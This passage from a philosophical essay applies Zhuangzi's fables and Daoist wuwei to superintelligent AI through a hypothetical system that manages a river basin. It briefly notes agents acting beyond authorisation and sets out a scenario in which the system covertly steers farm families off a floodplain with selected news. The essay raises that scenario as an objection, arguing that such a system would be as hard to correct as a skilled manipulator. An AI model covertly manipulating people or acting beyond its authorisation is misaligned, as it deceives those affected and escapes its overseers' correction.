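One can hope that a superintelligence would understand the needs of others better than the marquis did. He had three days to notice that his seabird was starving. A system that could read faces and medical records would presumably notice harm to people sooner.

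Another story gives some support to this hope. Zhuangzi, looking down from a bridge over the river Hao, remarks that the fish are happy. When Huizi objects that he isn't a fish, Zhuangzi asks how Huizi, who isn't Zhuangzi, can tell what Zhuangzi doesn't know. In Guo's explanation, someone who lives on land can work out what water creatures enjoy by considering where he feels safe.

Guo's method closely resembles the one that killed the bird, since the marquis also started from what he enjoyed. It works only for someone who keeps the general idea, that creatures are happy where they feel safe, and drops particulars such as the wine. A more capable agent won't necessarily do this. D'Ambrosio makes a related point about the giant bird at the beginning of the *Zhuangzi*, which flies so high that it sees little more than blue sky and misses details that a smaller bird would notice.

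A superintelligence could also get the details right and still make a serious mistake. Confucius's remedy for birds is a suitable habitat, and a system that applied this to humans might design an excellent reserve for them, but the residents might not be able to turn it down. Zhuangzi's reply to the king of Chu shows that being able to turn down a good offer is part of what suits a human being. The king sent two officials to offer him the government of the state while he was fishing. Zhuangzi asked them about a sacred tortoise, three thousand years dead, that the king kept wrapped in cloth in his ancestral hall, and whether it would rather be dead and honoured or alive and dragging its tail in the mud. They said it would rather be alive, and Zhuangzi refused the offer and sent them away.

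### A river basin

A hypothetical case shows how these problems interact. A superhuman system runs a river basin, controlling two large dams and all the pumps and sluices below them. Rice farmers live in the middle valley, a city stands further down, and people in the delta live by fishing. The system forecasts rain and shares out water better than any team of engineers.

In Chinese legend, Gun tried to stop the great flood by damming it and failed. His son, the hero Yu, succeeded by digging channels that led the water to the sea. Mencius praised Yu for guiding the water without forcing it, so a Confucian could manage a river on much the same principle as a Daoist.

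For the developers, wuwei would mean not forcing the river to produce one result, such as the largest possible rice harvest. If they followed chapter 10 of the *Daodejing*, they also wouldn't control the system they had made. The users would have to want less from the river. Farmers would plant crops that can survive a dry year, and the city wouldn't expect green lawns in August. The system would open and close its gates as little as possible, leave some land for the river to flood, and let villages settle their own quarrels over water.

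But if the developers hold back, they can't make sure that the system does. In 2026, AI agents acted beyond what their developers had authorised. To restrain the system, the developers would need to test it, limit which gates it could open and keep the power to shut it down, all of which interferes with it. A Daoist could accept these controls as a small interference that prevents a larger one. But the developers would then need a way to compare interferences, and wuwei doesn't provide one.

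Wuwei towards the river also conflicts with wuwei towards people. The delta needs the silt and fish that the spring flood brings. If the system leaves the river alone, the flood covers the farmers' seedlings and they lose their crop, but holding the water back forces the river and ruins the fishing. The farmers and the fishers can both say that they only want to go on living in their own way.

Then a storm comes, and the system calculates a one-in-twenty chance that a levee will fail overnight and endanger 100,000 people. It can prevent this by opening a gate and flooding forty farms, but the owners refuse. Opening the gate anyway would coerce them, while keeping it closed seems to let the water take its course, although much of the water is there only because the system stored it.

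Yang and colleagues would have the system use a logic with four values, instead of just true and false, to suspend a conflict like this and pass it to humans to decide. That is a good rule for disputes that can wait, but here the gate stays closed while people deliberate, so suspending the decision has the same effect as deciding to keep the gate closed. The residents would do better to agree in the dry season on when the system may flood the farms, how much warning it must give and who will pay the owners.

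The system could also avoid such nights by getting the farmers to leave the plain. It could send each family selected news about jobs in the city and crop advice that favours higher ground, without ever ordering anyone to move, and after fifteen years the plain would be empty. In chapter 17 of the *Daodejing*, people hardly know that the best ruler exists, and when his work is done they say that it happened *ziran*, of itself, as the families would probably say of their move.

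A Daoist would rightly object that a system with a plan for the plain isn't practising wuwei. But the families couldn't tell the difference, and people who hardly know that a ruler exists can't supervise him. They would find a system that fitted Laozi's description perfectly as hard to correct as a skilled manipulator.

### Orientation without guarantees

Defenders of the classical approach can answer all four problems at once by saying that traditions survive by being reinterpreted and that they offer guidance rather than guarantees. D'Ambrosio takes roughly this position.

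The history of the texts supports reading the *Zhuangzi* with AI in mind, and it is no objection that Zhuangzi knew nothing of computers. A philosopher who reads the book this way is continuing an old practice. Lynn says that Guo explained its fables and anecdotes through a coherent system "largely of his own making". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guo was prepared to contradict the book. For example, where the *Zhuangzi* leaves open whether there is a creator, Guo answers that there isn't one.

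Such an orientation can be useful. An engineer who remembered the seabird might spend a month in the delta before deciding what the system should measure. The head of an AI company who is watching only the competitor ahead might learn to look for other dangers from the story of Zhuangzi and the magpie. Zhuangzi was hunting a strange magpie with a catapult when he saw that it was stalking a mantis, which was about to seize a cicada. The magpie and the mantis were both too intent on their prey to notice the danger behind them. Alarmed, Zhuangzi threw down his catapult and ran, and a gamekeeper chased him, taking him for a poacher.

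But if the new meaning comes from a modern reader, the age of the text is no evidence that the meaning is true. Guo's system depends on his own arguments, and anyone who claims that AI belongs to the unity of heaven and humanity likewise has to argue for it. Liu Xiaogan's objection to Yu also applies, because a unity that broad can orient people towards almost anything.

A defender who offers an orientation without a guarantee concedes the most on safety. The orientation may make developers who adopt it humbler and users less greedy, but it would affect a superintelligence only if somebody could build it into the machine and check that it was there. The defender therefore has to look elsewhere for a way to check, and for a reason to go ahead if nobody can.
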